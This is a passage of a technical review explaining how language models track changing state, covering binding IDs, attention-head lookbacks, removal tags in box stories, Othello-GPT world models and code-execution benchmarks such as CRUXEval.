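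The formula also assumes that accuracy stays constant, which Sinha and colleagues found to be false. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to write the new running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain an error.

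To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier totals with artificial histories that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even for larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A model trained to continue text plausibly continues a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not show the effect, perhaps because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the text and they did not refer back to their earlier answers.

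Self-conditioning makes errors cluster, but it cannot lower the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first error. A decline in accuracy on an error-free history does lower that chance, and Sinha and colleagues also found this decline in smaller models. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where a few mistakes are acceptable or the model can recover.

Some parts of a step are less reliable than others. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tests CWM, a transformer that writes out the values of variables as a program runs, on S5 problems with 8 to 128 steps. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it wrote down the wrong operation rather than applying the operation incorrectly. When the researchers supplied the correct operation at every step, it was still 90 percent accurate at 128 steps. If that figure is the share of correct final states and the errors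 are independent, the model updated the state correctly on about 99.92 percent of steps.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a harder task. A model had to compute MD5, a function that turns a file into a short fingerprint, through a long series of tool calls, each depending on the one before. Because every intermediate value has one correct answer, the researchers could trace each failed run to a single original error. Most often, the model rotated the four stored values in the wrong order, or skipped or repeated steps. Arithmetic errors were rare. One skip, from 40 to 48, recurred in several failed runs, so at least some errors depend on where the model is in the task. Repeating a calculation and taking the most common result can remove random arithmetic errors, but it is less likely to remove an error that tends to recur in the same place.

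In the same study, runs collapsed within 12 to 24 steps if the software did not return the model's earlier reasoning to it. Removing old reasoning may have protected the Qwen3 models from their past mistakes, but those models still had the dictionary and the running totals in their text. A model can do without its earlier reasoning only if the state is written down somewhere else.

The formula also ignores that models can sometimes correct their own errors. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that correction without outside feedback is unreliable and can make answers worse. In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 percent of its errors, while a stronger model corrected only 16.7 percent, possibly because the few errors it made were harder to spot. Even if a model that was 99.9 percent accurate caught a quarter of its errors in time and introduced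 no new ones, its chance of completing 1,000 steps would rise only from 37 to 47 percent.

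## Pretrained models: how a name is tied to its value

Whether or not a model writes down intermediate states, it has to find the right value in the text. Even plain recall, such as completing "Box 1 contains the" when nothing has changed since the description, requires binding, which means linking the box to its content. The model cannot have learned this link in training, because the pairing exists only in the prompt. In short lists, pretrained models bind mainly by numbering the pairs and looking up the object by its number. In longer lists, the numbers become harder to tell apart, and the models rely more on other links.

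### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that a model marks both members of a pair with the same abstract label, called a *binding ID*. In their main task, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then has to name the city where one of them lives. If the hypothesis is right, the vectors at "Alice" and "France" share one binding ID, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country with Bob's binding ID.

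The vector at "France" should then contain only the country and the tag, so a vector from the same place in another text should work as a replacement. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30B, keeping all other vectors of the description fixed. For example, if the replacement came from a text whose first country was Italy, the model should place Alice in Rome. The model's answers changed as predicted.

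The researchers also tested whether the tag is simply the location in the text. LLaMA adds position information inside each attention layer, so they could change a stored vector's apparent position. Moving the two people's vectors past each other hardly changed the answers. Moving the countries' vectors had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country came later, regardless of who lived there.

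The most direct test changes the tags themselves. Suppose the vector for country $a$ in pair $k$ is a sum,

$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k) ,$$

where $f(a)$ represents the country and $b(k)$ the tag. Averaging over many texts cancels out the countries and leaves the difference between two tags, $b(1) - b(0)$. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. This swaps the tags but not the countries. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model still preferred the answer that the text supports.

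| Tags swapped on | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 99% | 100% |
| the countries | 0% | 3% |
| the people | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |

A model guessing at random between the two candidate answers would score about 50 percent. A score near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Changes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect.

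Tags taken from one kind of sentence also work in other kinds. In texts with three pairs, the researchers erased the tags and added back the differences between tags taken from the same task or from other tasks. Accuracy was 88 percent with tags from the same task, 87 percent with tags from sentences that list all the people before all the countries, and 71 percent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, where chance is 33 percent. The interventions worked better in larger models. However, two tags had to be far enough apart. When the researchers gave both pairs similar tags, accuracy dropped to about chance.

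Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in texts that list answer options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", before a film review. The model they tested stored each letter together with its option instead of connecting them through a tag. Replacing the vectors at the end of the option's text with those from another text was almost enough to change which letter the model chose, even though the tokens there were the same in both texts.

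### Four groups of attention heads

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used path patching to find the attention heads that perform the lookup in LLaMA-7B. Each prompt describes seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". They worked backward from the output and named the groups of heads A to D, so information flows from D to A.

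| Group | Heads | Where they operate | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | at the "F" in the description | gather information about the clause |
| C | 20 | at the "F" in the question | retrieve that information and detect the pair's place in the list |
| B | 7 | at the final "the" | bring the place to the final token |
| A | 40 | at the final "the" | use the place to find the object and copy its name |

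The first three groups pass on the object's position. Group A then copies the word "apple" directly from the "apple" token, so the word does not pass through the box label.

To establish this, Prakash and colleagues patched heads between two texts whose boxes and objects were all different. In the first text, the document is in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In the second, the question is about the third box listed, which contains a computer. When they patched the position-carrying heads from the second text into the first, the model tended to answer "cross", the third object in the first text. If those heads had carried the object's name, the model would have answered "computer". The role of group D is less certain, because its heads did not clearly carry the object, the label or the position.

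"Position" means something different here than in the experiment where moving vectors around in the text made no difference, so the two results need not conflict. A model that numbers the pairs as it processes them would produce both results, because changing a vector's apparent location afterwards does not change its number. Further patching experiments fit this idea. With an introductory sentence before the list in one of the two texts, 35 percent of patches still led to the predicted object. With an extra box and object at the start of the list, 25 percent did. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model counts the pairs from the beginning. However, the highest success rate across these variants was 38 percent, so either the patched heads carry only part of the position signal or the model also uses other cues.

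#### What fine-tuning changes

Training LLaMA-7B further on arithmetic problems raised its accuracy on the box task from 66 to 82 percent. To test whether the improved models used a new mechanism, the researchers kept only the 72 heads they had found in the original model and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average.

| Model | All heads | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| original LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% |
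| trained further on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| trained further on arithmetic, small added matrices only | 82% | 73% |
| trained further on arithmetic, without that restriction | 82% | 72% |

The same heads therefore account for most of the performance of all four models. A separate search in each of the two arithmetic models found 175 heads, which fall into the same functional groups. Prakash and colleagues describe these larger sets as approximate supersets of the original one, though only 54 of the original 72 heads appear in the matching groups. When the researchers kept only the 175 heads from one of these models in the original LLaMA, its accuracy rose from 66 to 77 percent, so some of the removed heads must have been lowering the score of the correct object.

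To locate the improvement, they ran the original model and an arithmetic model on the same text and copied head outputs from the arithmetic model into the original. Copying group A's outputs alone brought the original up to the arithmetic model's level. But these outputs contain the answer, so copying them would help no matter which earlier step had improved. Group B's results are more informative. Its heads carry the position and not the object, and copying their outputs also raised accuracy substantially, which indicates that the arithmetic models have a clearer position signal.

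### Lookbacks

Earlier tokens cannot receive information from later ones, so a model processes each fact without access to the question that may later require it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a general solution they call a *lookback*. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as "second character". One copy, the *address*, stays at an earlier token beside the information that may be useful later, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. An attention head uses the pointer as its query and the address as its key. Because they match, the head copies the payload to the later token.

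Suppose Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model needs two lookbacks:

| | First lookback | Second lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Address, at the word "coffee" | second character, second object | second drink |
| Pointer, at the final token | second character, second object | second drink |
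| Payload | second drink | the word "coffee" |

The payload of the first lookback becomes the pointer of the second. In layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B, the final token contains a reference to the second drink, and from layer 56 on it contains the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues tested this with a second story in which Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the vector at the final token, a colon, from that story into the original. Patching after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", as expected if the vector already contained the word. Patching in layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", the wrong answer to both questions. The patch had transferred a reference to the first drink, which is beer in the original story. A vector that contained only the answer would have produced "tea". Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model had answered correctly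 without patching.

The model uses a third lookback when the text adds that Bob can observe Carla. The correct answer to what Bob believes the cup contains then changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Patching only the added sentence changed the model's answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to patch both. These results make sense if the added sentence holds an address and the later tokens hold a pointer that has to match it. The payload may identify the observed character, but a story with only two characters cannot show this clearly.

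### Three ways to find a value in a list

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 pairs in *Mixing Mechanisms*, because in a list of two, every pair is either first or last. They distinguished three ways a model might find the right item. *Positional* retrieval uses the pair's place in the list. *Lexical* retrieval looks for the pair containing the name given in the question. *Reflexive* retrieval follows a pointer that the model stored with the other member of the pair and that leads to the answer's own token.

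Normally, all three lead to the same item. To separate them, the researchers patched the vector at the final token between two texts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Each mechanism predicts a different answer when the vector from the second text replaces the one in the first:

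| Mechanism | What the patched vector refers to | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| positional | the second pair | jam |
| lexical | Ann | ale |
| reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |
| none of these | nothing relevant | tea |

At the beginning and end of a list of 20, the position determined the answer almost entirely. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Many of the other answers were items close to the indicated position, so the model still tracked position approximately. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

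#### Why a model needs reflexive pointers

Word order determines which of the other two mechanisms takes over. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include the name Tim, so when a question asks about Tim, the model can find the answer by matching the name. The network that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch similarly stored a variable's name beside its number. But if the question is who loves tea, the answer is at "Tim", which the model processed before "tea" appeared, so it can't find that token by searching for "tea". The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and retrieve it when "tea" appears again in the question.

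Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by blocking attention in Gemma-2-2B. When the answer came first in its pair, accuracy fell to 6 percent if, in layers 8 to 12, the queried word in the question could not attend to its earlier occurrence or the token after it. When the answer came second, accuracy stayed at 90 percent even if that word could not attend to any listed item in any layer.

A further test ruled out that the supposed pointer is just the answer. The researchers patched in a vector from a text whose answer was "cod", a word missing from the first text. Patching just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer did not produce "cod", since the pointer had nothing to point to, but patching one layer later did.

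#### How the three combine

Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula to the model's answers after patching. It gives the item in pair $i$ the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\, [i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\, [i = i_R] ,$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the pairs to which positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval lead. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is a bell curve, because the position signal also raises the scores of neighbouring items. Its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list and is larger in the middle, and the lexical and reflexive weights also vary with the place.

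On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions scored 0.95. The earlier account, in which an exact position alone determines the answer, scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely. That score understates how useful position is, because the exact version puts all its probability on one item. With the bell curve, position alone averages about 0.76, more than either of the other mechanisms alone. The order of the pairs still matters a lot, but the model does not represent each pair's position exactly.

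This is consistent with the binding ID experiments, which used two or three pairs. Those experiments also found that similar tags confuse the model, which fits the problem in longer lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained probes to read a pair's place in the list from the model's internal vectors. The first and last places were easy to tell apart, but the middle ones overlapped, and they overlapped more as the list grew.

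The model can still answer correctly when its positional signal is blurred, because the mechanisms agree in an ordinary prompt. The patching experiments deliberately made them conflict. When the researchers aligned the positional signal with the main alternative, the model consistently chose the item that both indicated. Long texts may be harder. With about 10,000 tokens of filler between the pairs, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first pair, and lexical retrieval also weakened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this might explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

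### Links that never change

In all these experiments, each name gets one value and keeps it. This is true even in the restaurant stories, where no character refills a cup. The tasks therefore belong to the lowest of the four levels of state tracking, and the mechanisms they reveal are for retrieving values.

Tang and colleagues found that a model partly reuses the box circuit when another object is put into a box, but this only requires linking one more object to the box. If the apple is moved from Box 1 to Box 2, the text still contains the original description, with the apple and Box 1 in the same clause. Their shared place in the list, the box's name and any pointer stored there would all still lead from Box 1 to the apple. To answer correctly, the model must cancel or override that link, and experiments on texts in which nothing changes can't show how it does so.

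## Pretrained models: what happens when the state changes

A model could deal with outdated links by keeping a running record of all the boxes and correcting it after every sentence. It could also wait until it knows which box the question is about, and only then collect everything in the text that affects that box. The evidence suggests that the pretrained models researchers have examined most closely use the second method. These models also cancel links crudely, suppressing an object in every box when it leaves one.

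### The box task

Kim and Schuster designed the box task so that the answer could not be inferred from any single word. Each of the seven boxes holds up to three objects, and up to 12 random operations add, remove or move objects. The model has to name the exact contents of a box. Since one operation affects at most two boxes, they grouped the questions by how many operations had affected the box being asked about. As a baseline, they used random guesses from the objects mentioned in the same clauses as the box.

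GPT-3 and Flan-T5, which were trained mainly on ordinary text, usually repeated the initial contents. GPT-3.5, which was also trained on code, consistently beat the baseline and was still right in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on the same box. In a wider comparison, the versions trained on code systematically did better than those without it. Kim and Schuster suspected that code was the cause, since a correct program depends on the current values of its variables, but OpenAI had published too little about its models to settle the question.

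*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* compared open models with versions that had trained further on code. On boxes whose contents had changed, the code versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B did consistently better than the originals. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. Further training on mathematics brought no consistent gain. Prakash and colleagues had found that arithmetic training improved LLaMA-7B's answers about boxes whose contents never change. That improvement did not carry over to boxes whose contents did change, where an arithmetic version scored 5.9 percent, the original scored 4.3 percent, and neither beat random guessing.

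The code versions had also trained for longer, on 500 billion extra tokens for Code Llama and 2 trillion for DeepSeek-Coder. The study has no model trained on as much extra ordinary text, so it cannot fully separate the effect of code from that of more training. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* adds that moving objects between abstract places such as Box 1 and Box 2 is unlike the implicit updating that ordinary reading requires.

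### Reading the boxes from the final token

Tang and colleagues studied the internals of three models processing box stories. They used CodeLlama-13B for most experiments, Llama-3.1-70B for stories with several operations, and Gemma-2-2B to check results on single operations. A typical story puts the peach in Box 1 and the apple in Box 0, later adds a watch to Box 1, moves the apple there too, and ends with "Box 1 contains the".

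If the model keeps a record of all the boxes, a probe should be able to read that record from one of its vectors. For each of 100 possible objects, the researchers trained a probe on the vector at the final "the" to predict which box the object was in, if any. For objects mentioned in the story, accuracy in CodeLlama stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. A second set of probes predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question was about. Their accuracy reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. Llama showed the same contrast.

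The 0.9 overstates how well the second set worked, because most objects in a story are not in the queried box and a probe can score well by usually predicting that an object is absent. These probes found 63 percent of the box's contents, and 57 percent of the objects they predicted to be in the box were there. They still did far better than similar probes at the box numbers inside each operation, which tested whether the model had updated the affected boxes by that point. In CodeLlama, those probes found 29 percent of the contents, and only 13 percent of the objects they predicted to be present were correct. The researchers also tried probes at the full stop after the last operation and at the other words of the question, but the final "the" gave the best results.

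Tang and colleagues trained probes for each earlier state and found no sign that the model applies the updates one after another at the final token, using a new layer for each. If it did, the contents of the box before the last update would be readable in earlier layers than the final contents. Instead, the older states were most readable in about the same layers as the final one, with lower accuracy. This is expected if only the final state is present, because a box that gains an apple keeps everything else it held, so its old and new contents overlap.

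They conclude that once the question names a box, the models gather the relevant updates in parallel at the last token, rather than building up the state sentence by sentence or layer by layer.

It is less clear how far these results apply to competent tracking, because the probed models were often wrong. CodeLlama gave the complete contents of a non-empty box in 2 to 29 percent of cases, depending on how many operations had affected the box. Llama did so in 26 to 56 percent. The researchers restricted the test for earlier states to stories that the model had answered correctly, which removes part of the problem. But Llama's accuracy rose to between 57 and 91 percent with two worked examples in the prompt, and the probes did not cover that setting. Other measurements on CodeLlama suggest that worked examples may change the mechanism.

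### Putting, removing and moving

When a story puts a new object into a box, the model finds it in much the same way as an object from the initial description, using attention heads that pass along its position in the text. The heads that link the object to its box are mostly different, but the later heads overlap, and both circuits carry the position in nearly the same directions in the residual stream. The mechanism is better at finding one object than at combining the original contents with additions. After a single addition, the first object CodeLlama named was correct 91 percent of the time, but the model gave the full contents only 19 percent of the time. It tended to list either the original objects or the added ones.

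Removal is harder to study because success means a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues first compared an object's score with and without a sentence that removes the object. Surprisingly, adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the story. Removed objects gained the least, so they fell in the ranking. Objects removed from a different box also fell relative to the rest, but less far.

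To find the cause, the researchers trained 700 probes, one for each object-box pair, to tell whether the object was absent, present or removed. In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", the early layers carried this information at both "jar" and the box number. The researchers then erased it in one place at a time. Erasing it at "jar" brought the jar back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model therefore did not use the information at the box number, even though the probes read it more accurately there.

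Removal is global because the word "jar" comes before the box number, so the vector at "jar" cannot depend on which box the sentence is about to name. That vector can carry a tag that means "removed", but not one that means "removed from Box 2". Additions work differently, since the tag that marks an object as present has its main effect at the box number.

A move puts a removal tag on the object and a presence tag at the destination. For the apple to appear in its new box, the presence tag has to outweigh the removal tag, and how the model weighs them is unknown. Tang and colleagues also could not trace how the removal tag leads to the lower ranking. They tried to transfer the tag by patching its position in the list, but this worked in only about 15 percent of cases.

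Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested showed similar changes in ranking, including Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. The paper classifies these two as models without code pretraining, so global removal is probably not a side effect of learning from code.

### Three predicted failures

The original box task cannot reveal global removal, because each object occurs only once in the whole story. If the only jar leaves Box 2, suppressing the jar everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 stories for each of three situations in which it gives the wrong one:

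- The hat is in Box 3, and the story says to remove the hat from Box 0, where there is none. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and someone removes the pill from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain its own pill.
- Someone removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and how many of these failures disappeared when the researchers erased the removal tag in the best single layer.

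| Situation | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| same object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| object put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

These failures are stronger evidence than the probes, because a model that kept a separate record for each box should not drop the hat from Box 3. CodeLlama often leaves objects out of its answers for other reasons, so some omissions might be unrelated to removal. But in the first two situations, most omissions disappear once the tag is gone, which suggests that the tag caused them. A reader might also take the instruction to remove a hat from a box without one as a mistake about the box number, but the story with two pills doesn't have this ambiguity.

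The prediction largely failed for the 70B model when the object came back. The model made the predicted mistake in about three of the 300 stories, too few for its 50 percent repair rate to be meaningful. Evidently the larger model can let a later addition override an earlier removal. The 13B model often fails to do this, and erasing the tag repaired only a quarter of its failures, perhaps because the model must also work out which operation came last. In the situation with the most failures, erasing the tag repaired two thirds of them, but this would still leave the 13B model wrong in about 29 percent of stories.

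Tang and colleagues also suggest that chain of thought helps because the removal signal at the box number fades as the story gets longer, and written steps divide the story into shorter stretches. But for removals the model uses a different signal, at the object, which stays about equally strong throughout, so fading cannot explain the benefit, at least for removals.

### Beakers

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) had earlier reached a more optimistic view of what pretrained models represent. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, they studied BART and T5, transformers in which an encoder reads the whole text before a decoder writes the continuation. Each text described seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. After the models were trained further on such texts, linear probes could recover the final contents of about 75 percent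 of the beakers from the models' representations of the words that described each beaker's *initial* contents.

The researchers also tested whether the models used this information. In one text, someone emptied the first beaker, and in another, the second. The researchers replaced the second beaker's vectors in the first text with those from the second text, which should make both beakers look empty to the model. T5 then continued with an instruction compatible with two empty beakers 75 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent without the replacement.

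Kim and Schuster reanalysed these results and found that most of the questions were easy. In 62.7 percent of cases the beaker had not changed at all, so always predicting the initial contents would be right that often. In many others the beaker ended up empty, which a word like "drain" indicates. Only 12.4 percent of the cases required combining the initial contents with later instructions, and on those the probe was right 3.1 percent of the time. The replacement experiment has a similar weakness. It always used a beaker that someone had drained completely, so it shows that the beaker's description reflected the draining, but not that it held updated contents in general.

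Even a successful probe in this experiment would not contradict the results on boxes. In an encoder, the tokens describing a beaker can attend to later instructions, which is impossible in CodeLlama or Llama. An encoder could therefore gather all the updates to a beaker in parallel at its description, much as the box models gather them at the final token. A probe could then find the state of every beaker even though the model had not built it step by step.

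### Othello and chess

The best evidence that a transformer can represent a whole changing state comes from board games. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from game transcripts alone. In Othello, placing a disc flips every line of enemy discs that it encloses. A transcript names only the square where the new disc goes, so the network has to work out the flips. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network produces legal moves more than 99 percent of the time by first updating a representation of the board, then using it to find the legal moves. Linear probes can read the state of each square and which discs have just flipped.

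Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. The early evidence for chess was only behavioural. Kim and Schuster cite work by Toshniwal and colleagues in which GPT-2 learned to predict valid moves. This suggests that the model had information about the position but does not show where the network stored it.

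A network can represent the board without that representation affecting the moves it predicts. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could recover the board state even from a single-layer network, but only deep networks used this information to predict moves.

A different objection concerns how the network computes the board. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) lists among earlier work a 2024 LessWrong post titled *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. On this view, the network applies many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than a general procedure for flipping discs. For example, one rule might be that if someone has just played A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied, the disc on B4 has flipped. The network would still represent the board, but the representation could be wrong in positions that the rules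 do not cover, even if it is right in nearly all ordinary games.

An accurate board at every move also doesn't mean that the network computes each board by updating the previous one. The sequential algorithm needs a layer for every update, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to about 60 moves, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found that the board is already complete in the middle layers. The network must therefore compute most boards another way.

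### Which conflicts are real

"Maintaining a state" can mean having the full state available at every point, or computing each state from the one before. Othello-GPT does the first, and its depth rules out the second for whole games. The permutation networks of Li, Guo and Andreas also represent the full arrangement at every position, which they compute with something like an associative scan. The box models do neither, as far as the probes can tell. Their tasks and training differ in ways that could account for this:

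| Networks | Training on the task | When a correct prediction needs the state | Do updates name what changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | yes, and on nothing else | at every move | only the new disc, not the flipped ones |
| permutation networks | yes, with the correct state as a label | usually at every update | no |
| BART and T5 on beakers | yes, after pretraining on text | before every instruction | usually only the beakers |
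| box models | none | at the question, for one box | yes |

An Othello network must represent the whole board to list the legal moves. In a box story, almost any operation can follow any other, so a complete record of the state would barely help a model predict the next word. The results on games therefore show that training can produce such a record when a task requires it, which is consistent with the finding that general models do not keep one in box stories.

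The claims of Li, Nye and Andreas come closer to a real conflict because they concern pretrained models and English descriptions. But excluding the easy cases, there is little evidence that their models represented contents that had changed.

### Whether names explain the difference

Tang and colleagues attribute the contrast with permutation networks mainly to the explicit names in box stories, which let a model search for the sentences about an object without computing what any box holds.

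This shortcut is unavailable when an operation doesn't name the objects it moves. To follow "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", the reader has to know what Box 2 holds at that moment. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) uses such operations and notes that they make the chain of dependencies much deeper and so harder for a standard transformer. Kim and Schuster had already tested GPT-3.5 on such operations, and its accuracy quickly approached the baseline as the number of operations grew. They also trained T5 on the task, and it became nearly perfect when all operations named their objects. When some did not, almost all of its errors involved operations that depended on context.

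These results show that names make the task easier, as the explanation predicts, but not that a pretrained model would switch to step-by-step tracking without them. It might still collect updates at the end and fail more often. The permutation networks had also trained on the task itself and, in most experiments, received the correct state after every update. Either difference could be enough to produce a full running state. Tang and colleagues suggest that models tend to compute only what the current goal requires, and in a box story that goal is unknown until the last sentence.

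Two experiments would separate these explanations. One would apply the same probes to stories with unnamed contents. The other would train a network on stories with named contents, using the state of all the boxes as a label after every sentence. If that network kept a full record, the training signal would matter more than the names.

### What the failed probes leave open

Othello is the standard example of linear probes missing information because the network represents it in another form. The first study needed nonlinear probes to read the board well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then found that linear probes were enough if they classified discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white. The current player changes with every move, so "mine" alternates between black and white. A linear probe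 for colour fails because it would have to combine ownership with whose turn it is. The box probes could have failed for a similar reason if the models record contents in terms that the researchers did not think of.

The information may also be spread over many tokens. Each box's contents could be stored at the last sentence that changed them, so no single vector would hold the state of all seven boxes. The probes at the box numbers of each operation tested this, but only in the last layer, which at those positions mainly serves to predict the next word. The removal signal was clearest between layers 5 and 10. A separate test found no sign that removal tags accumulate from one sentence to the next, which is better evidence against a running record, at least for removals.

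The probes may also have had too little training data. The researchers trained the probes for the whole state on about 5,000 stories, with a separate probe for every object. If a story mentions around ten of the 100 objects, each object appears in only about 500 stories, or some 70 for each box, which is few for fitting a probe to vectors of several thousand numbers. A method that shared information across objects might do better.

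The search for earlier states at the final token would detect a model that applies one update per layer, but it would not rule out an associative scan, because in a scan the last position need not contain the earlier states in order.

Patching could test whether a model keeps a running record without assuming its format. An experimenter would start with two stories that put different contents in Box 4 and then continue with identical sentences about other boxes. They would copy the vectors of those later sentences from one story into the other, leave the sentences about Box 4 unchanged, and ask what Box 4 contains. The answer should change if the model carries a record forward, and stay the same if it goes back to the original sentences about Box 4.

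## Predicting what a program does

Each operation in a box story is written once and happens once, but a line of a program may run a thousand times or not at all. Predicting a program's output therefore means working out which updates take place as well as what they do. Without an interpreter, language models can now do this for most short functions if they can write out intermediate steps, but they are much less reliable on longer runs.

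### One loop, round by round

The following loop solves a programming contest problem. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly longer version as its worked example. `S` is a string of zeros and ones.

```
ans, cnt0, cnt1 = 0, 0, 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        dp0, dp1 = 1, cnt0 + cnt1
    else:
        dp0, dp1 = cnt1, cnt0 + 1
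    ans += dp1
    cnt0, cnt1 = dp0, dp1
print(ans)
```

Suppose `S` is 00110. The first character is 0, so the `if` branch runs. It sets `dp0` to 1 and `dp1` to 0 + 0 = 0. The next line adds `dp1` to `ans`, which stays 0, and the last line of the loop copies `dp0` and `dp1` into `cnt0` and `cnt1`. The second round starts from these new values.

| Character | Branch | `dp0` | `dp1` | `ans` | `cnt0`, `cnt1` afterwards |
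|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | if | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | if | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | else | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | else | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 | 2, 2 |
| 0 | if | 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 9 | 1, 4 |

The program prints 9. To predict this, a model has to carry three values from each round to the next, and a mistake in `cnt0` soon spreads to the other two.

Five objects have only 120 possible arrangements, but `ans` can grow without limit, which makes the associative scan harder to use. A network can't store a table of the next state for every current state, because even five variables with values from 0 to 99 have 10 billion joint states. It would need a more compact description of the combined effect of several rounds. The scan also needs a position in the text for each update. The characters of `S` provide those positions here, but a loop that begins `for i in range(1000)`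 has its body written only once for all 1,000 rounds.

Functions add the problem of *scope*, the part of a program in which a name refers to a particular variable:

```
x = 1
def f(x):
    x = x + 4
    return x
y = f(2)
```

The `x` inside the function becomes 6, while the `x` outside is still 1. An attention head that looked up the latest assignment to `x` would find the wrong variable.

A model could also work out the output of some programs without going through every round. If `S` repeats 01 for 1,002 characters, every 1 adds 2 to `ans`, and the zeros add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, for a total of 251,502. A correct output is therefore weak evidence that a model has simulated the program, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

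### CRUXEval

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) became the standard test of how well language models execute code without tools. A language model, Code Llama 34B, wrote 102,000 Python functions using common operations on strings, lists and dictionaries, along with inputs for them. The researchers ran the functions to get the correct outputs, then removed those with random behaviour, decimal arithmetic or heavy calculation, so that a good programmer could solve each problem in about a minute without taking notes. The benchmark consists of 800 of the remaining functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. A model has to predict the output for a given input or, in a second task, find an input that produces a given output.

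When models had to answer directly, GPT-4 predicted 63 percent of the outputs correctly, and the best open model predicted 44 percent. Reasoning in writing before answering raised GPT-4's score to 81.9 percent but did not help the smaller Code Llama 13B. By 2025, Meta's Code World Model had reached 94.3 percent, which leaves little room to compare stronger models.

Some of GPT-4's errors look like failures to update a state. One function, slightly shortened here, loops over a list and appends items to it:

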